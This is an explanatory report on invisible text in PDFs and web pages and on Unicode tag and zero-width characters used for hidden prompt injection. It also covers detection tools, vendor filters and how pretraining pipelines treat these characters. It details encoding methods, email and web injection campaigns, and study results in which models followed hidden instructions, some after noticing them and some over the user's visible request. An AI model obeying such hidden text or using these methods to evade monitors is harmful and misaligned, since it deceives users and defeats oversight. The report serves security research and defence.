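Screen readers, which turn text into speech or braille, need the stored characters just as scrapers do. *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (The Inclusive Lens, 2026) describes a blind blogger's test of a one-page Sans AI document. Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, reported "content is empty" in two programs and read nothing in a third. VoiceOver's image recognition gave a three-sentence description that changed with each scan. When the blogger gave the file to Claude, extracting the text layer also produced nothing, but Claude read all nine paragraphs word for word from an image of the page.

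This is only one document and one AI model, but it shows who is harmed. RMIT acknowledges that systems that read images can still read the words, and presents the tool only as a defence against mass scraping. The tool therefore works only while OCR is too expensive to run on every page. RMIT also warns that the tool may affect copying, searching and automatic translation, but doesn't mention screen readers. The blogger argues that the output fails the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which require text that software can extract.

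ShieldFont is supposed to hide the decoys from screen readers and offer the real words after the browser solves a puzzle, which takes several seconds. The demo's HTML contains a notice about this, but the blogger never encountered it with VoiceOver in Chrome and heard the decoys instead. The developers advise against using ShieldFont on sites that accessibility law covers.

### Why a PDF's text can differ from its page

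PDF software draws and extracts text by separate routes. To draw a character, it uses the code to find a shape in the font. To extract the character, it normally tries three sources in turn, as Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain:

1. a table in the file, called ToUnicode, that assigns Unicode text to each code
2. the font's encoding and its names for glyphs, if there is no such table
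3. the code itself, treated as a Unicode code point

The PDF standard does not require the table to match the shapes. If someone changes the entry for R to A, the page still shows R, but copied or extracted text contains A instead. *Obfuscated PDF*, a guide on an Oxford website, describes a similar effect using the second source. It reports that Acrobat Reader extracts nonsense only if the author changes both the encoding and the glyph names.

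Liu and Ming looked for such differences systematically and confirmed 25, in four families:

| Family | Methods found | Example | Page shows | Program extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | 3 | alternative text meant for accessibility | SAFE | FRAUD |
| Hidden text | 11 | white, tiny or off-page text | nothing | the hidden text |
| Reading order | 3 | file stores the columns one after the other | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
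| Font decoding | 8 | misleading glyph names | ABC | CAB |

They tried all 25 methods on 16 PDF tools, and each method worked on at least one tool. Ten of the tools both display and extract text. Among those, Adobe Acrobat extracted text that differed from what it displayed for nine methods, and PDFium did so for 22.

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026. The altered documents contained harmless false claims or answers, and the prompts asked for a summary or a short answer. They counted a method as successful if the model repeated the false content in at least one of ten attempts. The number of successful methods ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4. This standard is lenient, but most of the successful methods worked at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 runs with unaltered documents, no model produced the false content.

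The software that prepares the document seems to affect vulnerability more than the model does. Three Anthropic models of different strength were vulnerable to the same 15 methods. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 in documents of one, 40 and 80 pages, but was vulnerable to 21 of them at 120 pages. Liu and Ming infer that it reads shorter PDFs as images and, probably to save money, switches to text extraction for long ones without any sign to the user.

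### Text that only machines receive

White text on a white background is an old way to influence search engines. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) notes that it has now appeared in a US court filing. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found hidden text addressed to AI systems in CVs, theses, research papers and blogs. Besides text that matches its background, Murray lists tiny or transparent text, text behind an image or beyond the edge of the page, and PDF layers with their display switched off. A web page can also hide text with a single style rule, such as `display: none`.

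Extraction tools differ in which hidden text they return. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common free tool, ignored hidden layers that ChatGPT could read. Testing a document with one tool therefore doesn't show what another will extract.

Much hidden text is legitimate. Websites often place labels off-screen for screen readers, and searchable scans usually have an invisible text layer over the image of each page. A pipeline that deleted all invisible PDF text would lose all the text in these scans.

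### The quiz with a sixth problem

In November 2026, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, described a small experiment with an algebra quiz. Two PDFs looked identical and showed five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second also contained a sixth problem:

t² − 11t + 24 = 0

It contained other additions, including a question about which AI was solving the quiz, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. Two of the visible questions were in reverse order in the file.

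Howard's team gave each PDF to Claude and Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet, without mentioning hidden text. Both assistants solved only the visible problems in the unaltered quiz. In the altered one, they also solved the hidden sixth problem, correctly finding t = 3 and t = 8.

Claude and Codex both noticed the discrepancy. Claude wrote that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway. Neither reproduced the film line, complied with the signing request or visibly answered the question about its identity.

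Each assistant processed each document only once, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. It does show that software that notices a difference between the text and the page also needs a rule for what to do next, such as asking the user whether the extra problem belongs to the assignment.

### Why Unicode cleaning can't detect this

Unicode cleaning examines code points, but a font or style rule can change what appears without changing any of them. The following table applies the methods above to *pay*:

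| Method | Stored text | After stripping and folding | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal with a Cyrillic а | override, y, а, p, end of override | yap | pay |
| Private-use font | three private-use code points | the same code points | pay |
| Misleading font | bay | bay | pay |
| Decoy word | walk | walk | pay |
| White text | pay | pay | nothing |

The last three rows contain only plain ASCII letters, so cleaning has nothing to change or flag. A cleaned file can still contain text that no reader saw.

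### Comparing the text with the page

A program can find these cases by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page. Murray's PhantomLint does this for PDFs and web pages:

1. It searches each block of text for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI system.
2. If it finds one, it draws the smallest part of the page that contains the block.
3. It runs OCR on that image.
4. It lists the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result.
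5. It raises an alarm if these words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. PhantomLint detected hidden text in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding it. In a study of 3,402 documents, its false-positive rate was about 0.092%, or roughly three documents. The OCR program Tesseract could read almost-white text on a white background that people would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

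The low false-positive rate applies to the whole procedure, including the search for suspicious phrases. That search also limits what PhantomLint can find. Its default list has ten phrases, such as "give a positive review", so it would miss an extra algebra problem, which resembles none of them. Step 4 compares words but ignores their order, so it would also miss visible words that a PDF stores in the wrong order.

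A pipeline for training data would need a broader comparison that covers every page, looks for words that appear only in the extracted text or only in the OCR output, and checks word order. It would also have to tolerate ordinary OCR errors. With such a comparison, the pipeline would keep the invisible text layer of a searchable scan, since the same words appear in the scanned image.

The main obstacle is processing time. Drawing the pages of research papers and running OCR on them took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per PDF on average. Their own scanner took less than 0.3 seconds, because it only inspects the file for structures that can make the extracted text differ from what is displayed. At those rates, one such machine would need about 230 days to process a million similar PDFs with OCR, or about three and a half days with the scanner.

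The scanner flagged all 25 methods, but Liu and Ming had written its rules for those methods, so this is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. They also ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 research papers. High-confidence warnings about replacement or hidden text affected less than half a percent of either group. High-confidence warnings about font decoding affected 6.81% of the research papers, mostly because the typesetting system LaTeX often omits the ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these font warnings by hand, and all were harmless. They therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files to compare with the displayed page, not to reject files outright.

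Using OCR alone would keep most hidden text out of a dataset, but it would leave no record that the file contained any. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector that reads only OCR output can miss hidden PDF content, while one that reads only embedded text can miss an attack that appears only in the image.

Neither the comparison nor the scanner can detect a server that sends bots a different page, because the text and image of the bot's copy may match. To detect this, a scraper would have to request the page again as an ordinary visitor and compare the two copies, allowing for prices, advertisements and other parts that change between visits.

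## Hidden instructions to language models

The hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz only gave two AI assistants extra work, but hidden text can also contain harmful instructions, such as to forward a fraudulent invoice. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. In direct injection, Google explains, the user tries to persuade a chatbot to ignore its rules.

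Indirect injection is possible because of how applications build a model's input. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence of tokens. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from outside data. The model may therefore follow instructions it finds in the page. A model that only writes summaries may then write a false one, while an *agent*, a model that can also take actions, may send messages or run commands.

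### What invisibility adds

Visible text is enough for an instruction to work if only the model reads the page. Invisibility matters when a person would otherwise notice the instruction, for example before pasting a text into a chatbot or approving an agent's next step. Many developers rely on such approval as a safeguard, but Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* (2024) points out that hidden text undermines it, because users may forward or approve text that they can't fully see.

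Models can also write invisible characters themselves. A reply that looks harmless may then contain private data, which leaks when the user copies the text elsewhere. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, warns that invisible characters may hide an instruction from monitoring systems as well as from the user. A monitor that searches for suspicious English phrases won't find them if they are written in tag characters.

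### From a demonstration to coding assistants

The security researcher Riley Goodside made the tag-character method public on January 11, 2024. He pasted simple text containing invisible instructions into ChatGPT, which then used OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to make a picture.

Within days, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, released a tool that converts text to tag characters and back. He suggested that models can read these characters because their training data contained some. He didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that models learn the characters like a substitution cipher. He also advised developers to remove tag characters from the input and output of their applications.

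In August 2024 Rehberger reported a more serious attack that used tag characters to help extract personal information from Microsoft Copilot through hidden links. Graves (2026) cites the attack in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, a study of hidden instructions. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* (2025) reports that a few vendors then fixed the problem in their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send text to a model.

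The same post shows why removing only tag characters isn't enough. Any two invisible characters can encode any data if one stands for 0 and the other for 1. With the two characters Rehberger chose, a letter takes eight invisible characters, or 24 bytes, compared with four bytes for a tag letter. The model also has to work out the encoding, whereas many models can read tag characters without help.

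In 2025 Rehberger turned to coding agents, which are more dangerous targets because they can often run commands on a programmer's computer. He found that Amazon Q Developer, Google's Jules and Sourcegraph's Amp followed instructions in tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed its product. It adds that many other applications are exposed if they use a model, such as Claude, that interprets these characters. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reported the Amazon problem on July 5 and recommended removing or neutralizing tag characters before any processing.

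GitHub (2025), the largest site for sharing program code, instead warns people about hidden Unicode text. Since May 2025 it has displayed a notice on files that contain such text, and it advises readers to open them in an editor that shows the characters. This lets people check the hidden text again without changing anyone's file, but it doesn't protect an agent that reads the file directly.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

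These reports show that attacks are possible, but not how often models follow hidden instructions. Graves tested this in February 2026 with 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. Graves counted a model as complying only if its reply contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

Graves encoded the instructions in two ways. One used tag characters, with one invisible character per letter. The other used binary code, with the zero-width space as 0 and the zero-width non-joiner as 1. A 12-character instruction therefore took 12 tag characters or 96 zero-width ones. There were four hint levels:

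- no hint
- a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) saying that certain code points contained a hidden instruction
- a system prompt with the full decoding rules
- the full rules, with the hidden text also ordering the model to disregard earlier instructions

Two encodings and four hint levels make eight versions of each question, and a ninth had no hidden text. This gave 30 × 9 = 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, usually three times each, both with and without a tool for running Python code. That produced 8,308 graded outputs. These are the compliance rates across all the versions with hidden text:

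| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Tools made a large difference because a model can easily make a mistake when it decodes 96 zero-width characters without them, whereas a few lines of Python decode the characters reliably. Graves found such code in many of the replies that followed the hidden instruction.

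But the high rates depend on the hints. Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. Three of the four hint levels included information about the hidden text, so they dominate the averages in the table. If all the groups were the same size, Sonnet's overall rate of 71.2% implies that it complied in more than 90% of its hinted runs with tools.

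Someone who plants text on a web page can't normally write the system prompt of the assistant that reads it. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of whether models can decode hidden text, and the unhinted ones as a measure of whether they do so spontaneously. The hinted results are relevant to attackers with more access, such as control over the description of a tool an agent uses. An attacker can also put a hint in the document itself. Rehberger's Amazon Q test included a short visible phrase that pointed to the hidden text and made the attack more reliable, but a careful reader could notice it.

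The two companies' models differed in which encoding they could read. With tools and either kind of hint, Opus followed every instruction in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of those in tag characters.

Graves also compared ordinary hidden requests with those that told the model to ignore earlier instructions. With this added instruction, compliance was lower for Opus (23.9%, versus 32.0% for ordinary requests) but higher for Sonnet (59.6% versus 43.7%). The instruction may not have caused Sonnet's higher rate, because every run with it included the full decoding rules, while the ordinary requests apparently included the runs without hints, which lowered their average.

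The five models were released between July 2024 (GPT-4o-mini) and December 2025 (GPT-5.2). Both companies have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. Newer models are probably better at decoding hidden instructions, but their developers may also have trained them to ignore such instructions or added filters.

### Hidden instructions in email

On October 22, 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that used tag characters to address AI agents. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's October 26 report, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings.

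The emails went mainly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's organisation, added a fake earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

Each email also contained a hidden instruction to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like an address in the organisation's accounts-payable department. The attackers apparently hoped staff or software there would treat an invoice forwarded from inside the organisation as genuine.

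The attackers wrote the instruction in tag characters and put it in an HTML element with white, one-pixel text and no height or width. Either method alone would have hidden it from most readers. The tag characters also hid the wording from programs that search for English phrases, but Sublime's detection system used their presence as a warning sign.

When Sublime tested several models on the emails, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any agent forwarding an invoice, so the campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this method, but not that it works.

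Other hidden instructions in email have targeted security software. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real attacks tried to make AI security tools rate a malicious message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with the instruction hidden in an invisible HTML element.

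The security company Barracuda found emails designed to influence both the recipient and the AI assistant summarizing the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant describe a dangerous message as urgent or legitimate. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda lists zero-width characters among four common hiding methods, along with HTML comments, invisible styling and Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. Barracuda didn't say how widespread these emails were. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for instructions in tag characters, it mostly found the phishing campaign that used the characters only to split words.

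### Hidden instructions on the web

Khodayari and colleagues carried out a much larger search, covering 1.2 billion addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches in groups and inspected unclear ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

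Two search services for internet-connected computers, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387. The instructions were rarely original, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The researchers assigned some instructions to more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
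| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote the hidden instructions were therefore website owners defending their content, like the users of Sans AI, and very few were trying to steal data.

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as HTML comments, metadata and HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. At least 87% were invisible to visitors when text hidden by styling is included. A scraper that keeps only a page's text will discard many of them because it doesn't save headers or comments.

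The researchers tested whether models obeyed by asking 13 models to summarize pages that each contained one of 100 instructions. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the complete server response. Small models were the most vulnerable and followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text.

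The researchers suggest that HTML helps because it shows a model that text is hidden, while in plain text a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. But the lower rates partly reflect failed runs. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of those with complete responses ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long for some models. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

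Google similarly searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model and finally human reviewers to remove false alarms. It mostly found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, requests for AI to stay away and harmless guidance for AI summaries. The malicious instructions were simple, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

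Other companies have found signs of organised activity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and takes this as evidence of shared tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

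Both Common Crawl searches looked for phrases in ordinary letters, so they would probably have missed the same phrases encoded in tag or zero-width characters. They show that hidden instructions exist on the web but provide almost no evidence of how many use invisible Unicode.

### Hidden text in student assignments

A teacher can use the same method to find out whether students copy their answers from a chatbot. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) built a free web tool for this, SteganoPrompt, and describe it in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. The tool adds an instruction in tag characters to an assignment. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot also pastes the instruction, which is to begin the reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed code. The teacher then searches the submitted work for that code.

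The code is visible in the chatbot's answer, so it catches only students who copy the answer without reading it carefully. An honest student is very unlikely to write the code by chance, but its absence doesn't show that a student avoided using a chatbot, because the student may have retyped the question, deleted the code or used a model that ignores tag characters.

The researchers tried four assignments three times on each model, with tests up to July 31, 2026:

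| Models | Tag characters reach the model? | Model follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to 4; Gemini 1.5 to 3 Pro; Grok 4 Fast; Qwen3-235B; GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | yes | every time |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Mistral Codestral | yes | less than half the time |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | never |
| Latest GPT-5; Mistral Large and Medium; Llama 3; Llama 4 Scout | no | never |

The ratings also draw on companies' announcements and earlier security reports, so they don't rest only on these 12 trials per model.

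The results for Claude 4 seem to conflict with *Reverse CAPTCHA*, where Claude models almost never followed hidden instructions without hints or tools. Different instructions may explain part of this. Graves's hidden text asked for a wrong answer, which conflicted with the user's question, while Aiersilan and colleagues asked for a reminder and a closing code, which a model can add to a correct answer. They also used the ordinary chat interface, where the model may have had tools, while Graves used the API. The near-zero rates in *Reverse CAPTCHA* don't show that models are generally safe from hidden instructions without hints.

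In August 2026 the researchers tested how students could avoid the trap, using Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without any precautions, the code appeared in all 18 trials. When the student told the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text, or to treat the text only as data, the code appeared in four of 51 trials. When the student asked only for an answer without extra lines, Gemini 3.6 Flash never added the code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro added it in all six trials and Grok in five of six. These two models evidently prioritized the hidden instruction over the user's visible request.

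Two newer models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't add the code. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarized them and said it hadn't followed them.

The researchers recommend telling students about the policy in advance and treating a match as a reason to talk to the student, never as proof of misconduct. Disclosure weakens the method, since a student who expects hidden text can avoid it with one sentence. The researchers accept this because they expect an announced policy to deter more copying than the codes detect, but they haven't tested that in a classroom. They also report that the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, announced the use of hidden marks in reviewers' materials to detect reviews copied from a language model.

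### Who removes the characters

A model can follow a hidden instruction only if the characters reach it. Li and colleagues tested this with the free web versions of three chatbots. They placed invisible characters between the letters A and B, asked the chatbot to repeat the text exactly, and counted how many of their 130 characters came back:

| Chatbot | Typed text | Text file |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 130 | 130 |
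| Le Chat (Mistral) | 130 | 0 (returned visible codes instead) |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 33 |

ChatGPT seems to remove tag characters in particular. Of the 130 characters in the test, 97 were tag characters, and ChatGPT returned 33 from a file, exactly the number left without them. The test can't show whether the software removed them before or after the model read the text. But Aiersilan and colleagues also infer that OpenAI filters tag characters from the input to its GPT-5 models.

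The results in *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggest that OpenAI's API has a similar filter. GPT-5.2 decoded zero-width characters but hardly ever decoded tag characters, even when given the rules and a Python tool. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizer may merge tag characters, but GPT-4o's tokenizer produced tokens for all 130 of Li and colleagues' characters. A filter that runs before the tokenizer is therefore more likely. Such a filter would block tag characters, the easiest method, but hidden messages could still use zero-width characters.

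Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the failures of Mistral's and Meta's models to tokenizers that lose the tag characters. This is doubtful for Mistral, because its Le Chat assistant returned every character that Li and colleagues typed. The models may have received the characters but failed to decode them or follow the hidden instructions.

Companies disagree about who should deal with the problem. FireTail, a security company, reported the problem in Gemini to Google on September 18, 2025. According to BeyondMachines, Google declined to fix it and classified it as social engineering, which means tricking a person rather than exploiting a software flaw. Aiersilan and colleagues add that Google doesn't plan to remove the characters for Gemini. The classification makes some sense when an attacker persuades someone to paste text into a chatbot, but it fits email assistants poorly because they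 may read an attacker's message before the user has done anything.

Rehberger has mainly asked application developers to filter the characters, and Sourcegraph did so. Developers know what their users need, so they can choose a filter to suit them. For example, a program that reads English invoices can delete far more invisible characters than one that handles Persian text. But each developer has to know about the problem, whereas a single filter at the model's provider would protect every application that uses the model.

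Graves thinks the strongest defence is to filter at the tokenizer, because the model then never receives the hidden text. He recommends removing tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters, but keeping the joiners that are necessary in ordinary text.

If a filter at the provider keeps no record of what it removes, neither the model nor the application can tell the user that someone tried to hide an instruction. Claude Opus 5 could warn its user only because the characters reached it. An application can avoid this problem by recording the characters before it deletes them, as a spam filter does.

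## What pretraining pipelines keep, remove and change

Language models gain most of their knowledge during *pretraining*, when they are trained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from web crawls. A pretraining pipeline is the series of programs that turns crawled pages into training text. It discards most pages and edits many of the others, so it can remove an unusual character on its own or along with the whole page.

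### One page through the pipeline

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented pipelines. The pipeline produced about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Two imaginary English pages show what such a pipeline does with odd characters. One has a single zero-width space, inside the word *pay*. The other has Cyrillic look-alikes in place of every a, e and o.

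An extraction program first takes the main text out of the HTML. The Cyrillic letters survive this step because they are ordinary letters, but the zero-width space may not. Python's standard test for printable characters rejects every format character, so an extractor that keeps only white space and characters that pass this test would delete the zero-width space and the non-joiners on Persian pages.

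Many pipelines also repair text that was decoded with the wrong encoding. In UTF-8, the zero-width space has the bytes E2 80 8B. Software that reads these bytes as Windows-1252, an older Western European encoding, shows the three characters â€‹. A repair program looks for such sequences and converts them back, which in this case replaces three visible characters with an invisible one.

Next, a classifier identifies the language. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which relies on short runs of characters. If a zero-width space follows "fun" in "funding", the word loses the three-character runs *und* and *ndi* and gains three runs that include the space. One such word has little effect on a page of several hundred words. But on the Cyrillic page, most words contain a disguised letter, so the classifier may assign another language or one of GlotLID's labels for noise.

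FineWeb2 keeps a document only if the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold, which depends on the scores of all documents in that language:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

In tests, Arabic and Russian did best with confidence thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one of about 0.3. The same drop in confidence score could therefore remove a Russian page but not a Swahili one.

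Quality filters then remove pages that don't look like normal prose. Many of their rules come from Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, which describes DeepMind's model Gopher. Among other things, a page needed:

- between 50 and 100,000 words
- an average word length of 3 to 10 characters
- at least one alphabetic character in 80% of its words
- at least two of the words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*

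One zero-width space doesn't affect whether a page passes these rules. Putting an invisible character between all the letters of a five-letter word raises its length only to nine. Putting two in each gap raises it to 13, and a page full of such words would fail. The Cyrillic page passes the alphabetic rule, because Cyrillic letters are alphabetic, but fails the last rule, because replacing a, e and o leaves *with* as the only intact word on the list. If the author had replaced only a and e, as Wolff and Wolff did in their detector test, *to*, *of* and *with* would remain and the page could pass.

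FineWeb2 uses separate word lists and limits for each language. For about a third of its languages, many documents were actually in a related, more common language, so FineWeb2 also checks for words typical of the rarer one. Those words would not match the list if a page spelled them with a misplaced joiner.

These filters remove far more text than character cleaning does. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that heuristic and language filters reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. The symbol filters alone removed 56.5 billion. One rule targets documents with too few letters and digits. Tag characters are neither, so a long message hidden in them would bring a page closer to failing that rule.

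Finally, deduplication removes repeated pages. Exact methods compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the whole text, so they miss a copy that differs by a single zero-width space. FineWeb2 uses MinHash, which compares overlapping groups of five words and tolerates a few differences.

The order of these steps varies. The code page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* lists encoding repair in the last stage, so language classification, deduplication and filtering all run on unrepaired text. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.2-terabyte Scandinavian and English corpus whose pipeline starts with character cleaning. Its filters therefore run on cleaned text, but they cannot use invisible characters as a warning sign unless the pipeline has recorded them.

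### What survives websites and PDFs

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether their invisible data marks would last from publication to training. They inserted each of their 130 invisible characters into posts, articles or documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. They then tried to recover the characters by copying the displayed text and by reading the pages' source code.

They recovered all 130 characters from all four websites. In the source code, Reddit had converted all 130 into escape codes, and LinkedIn had converted 105. An escape code still identifies the original character, but a scraper has to decode it to recover that character.

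PDFs preserved far fewer. The researchers created one with ReportLab, a Python library, and extracted the text with another, PyMuPDF. Only 20 of the 130 characters came back while also staying invisible on the page. With the font Helvetica instead of DejaVuSans, only two did. The result of copying the text by hand depended on the viewer:

| PDF viewer | Characters recovered (of 130) |
|---|---|
| Evince | 20 |
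| Gmail | 20 |
| Chrome | 19 |
| Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| Firefox | 0 |

It makes sense that the font matters, because a PDF mainly stores references to glyphs, and a font may have no glyph for an invisible character. Other programs that write PDFs may preserve more or fewer characters.

Developers can also read PDFs as images, which removes the original's invisible characters but may introduce new ones. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026), some language models inserted unneeded joiners and non-joiners while correcting OCR errors in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A stray joiner in a corpus may therefore have come from a model rather than a person.

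### What survives the cleaning programs

Li and colleagues also rebuilt the cleaning pipelines of six public corpora. They reused the official code where they could and wrote missing functions from the published descriptions. They then put invisible characters into a sample sentence and ran it through each pipeline.

| Corpus | Characters removed (of 130) |
|---|---|
| C4 | 0 |
| CCNet | 0 |
| RedPajama | 0 |
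| Dolma | 0 |
| FineWeb | 0 |
| The Pile | 7 |

The Pile's pipeline removed U+FEFF, the byte order mark, and U+206A to U+206F, which are deprecated Arabic controls. None of the six pipelines removed the zero-width space, the joiners or the tag characters.

These reconstructions don't show what commercial developers do, since most keep their pipelines secret. The test also started with a sentence from a text dataset instead of a web page, so it may have missed deletions that an extraction program would make. The test would be worth repeating with complete HTML pages.

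Li and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that some pipelines give text with invisible characters a lower quality score and may drop the whole document. The model then never trains on that document, even though the pipeline removed no characters from it. Their own marks add about 16 characters for every 32 words, or half a character per word, which would hardly change the average word length that Gopher's filter checks. Longer hidden messages are more likely to push a page over a limit.

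### Why the Pile lost seven characters

The seven characters are all on the list that ftfy deletes. ftfy is a free Python library for repairing damaged text, and developers often use it in data pipelines. According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions*, its function for control characters removes:

- most ASCII control characters
- the deprecated Arabic controls, U+206A to U+206F
- the byte order mark, U+FEFF
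- U+FFFC, a placeholder for an embedded object such as an image
- U+FFF9 to U+FFFB, which mark annotations between lines

The match suggests that ftfy or a similar rule caused the Pile result. The zero-width space, the soft hyphen and the variation selectors are not on the list.

ftfy used to remove tag characters but stopped because some flag emoji use them, according to a comment in its *test_characters.py*. The current test passes only if ftfy leaves the Welsh flag unchanged. A rule that keeps the whole tag block also keeps hidden sentences written in tag characters. The criteria of Freytag and colleagues would separate these from valid flags.

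By default, ftfy also applies NFC, straightens curly quotation marks, splits joined letters such as ﬁ, and converts fullwidth characters to normal ones. NFKC makes the last two changes too, but it also converts superscripts, which ftfy leaves alone by default. Developers can switch each change on or off, so readers need to know a pipeline's settings to tell which characters ftfy changed. FineWeb2 uses ftfy to fix encoding errors. With the default settings, ftfy would also delete the seven characters that the Pile lost.

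### How other projects treat characters

Projects that focus on one language or subject often edit characters more than general web pipelines do. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose pipeline does the following:

1. It converts all line endings to one form.
2. It applies NFC.
3. It deletes soft hyphens.
4. It deletes control and format characters, except for newlines and tabs.
5. It replaces unusual spaces with ordinary ones and shortens runs of spaces.

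Normalizing line endings has to come first, probably because step 4 would otherwise delete carriage returns, which some files use to separate lines. Step 4 also removes the joiners from emoji and would introduce spelling errors into Persian text, though neither matters much in a Turkish corpus. It does not remove variation selectors, which Unicode classifies as combining marks.

The Turkish pipeline applies NFC before it deletes invisible characters, so an accent may remain separate from its letter if a format character stood between them. *PrahokBART* (Kaing, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) recommends deleting invisible characters first for Khmer, because its normalization rules don't account for them and can fail when they are present.

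Khmer also shows why NFC isn't enough for every language. The vowel sign U+17BE looks the same as U+17C1 followed by U+17B8, and typists use whichever is easier on their keyboard. Unicode doesn't define the two as equivalent, so NFC doesn't merge them. Kaing and colleagues apply separate Khmer rules so that both have the same encoding.

Deleting a no-break space instead of replacing it with an ordinary space joins the words on either side. The program used by Öhman and colleagues may do this, because they give soft hyphens and no-break spaces as examples of the characters that their first step removes, and they convert unusual spaces to ordinary ones only afterwards.

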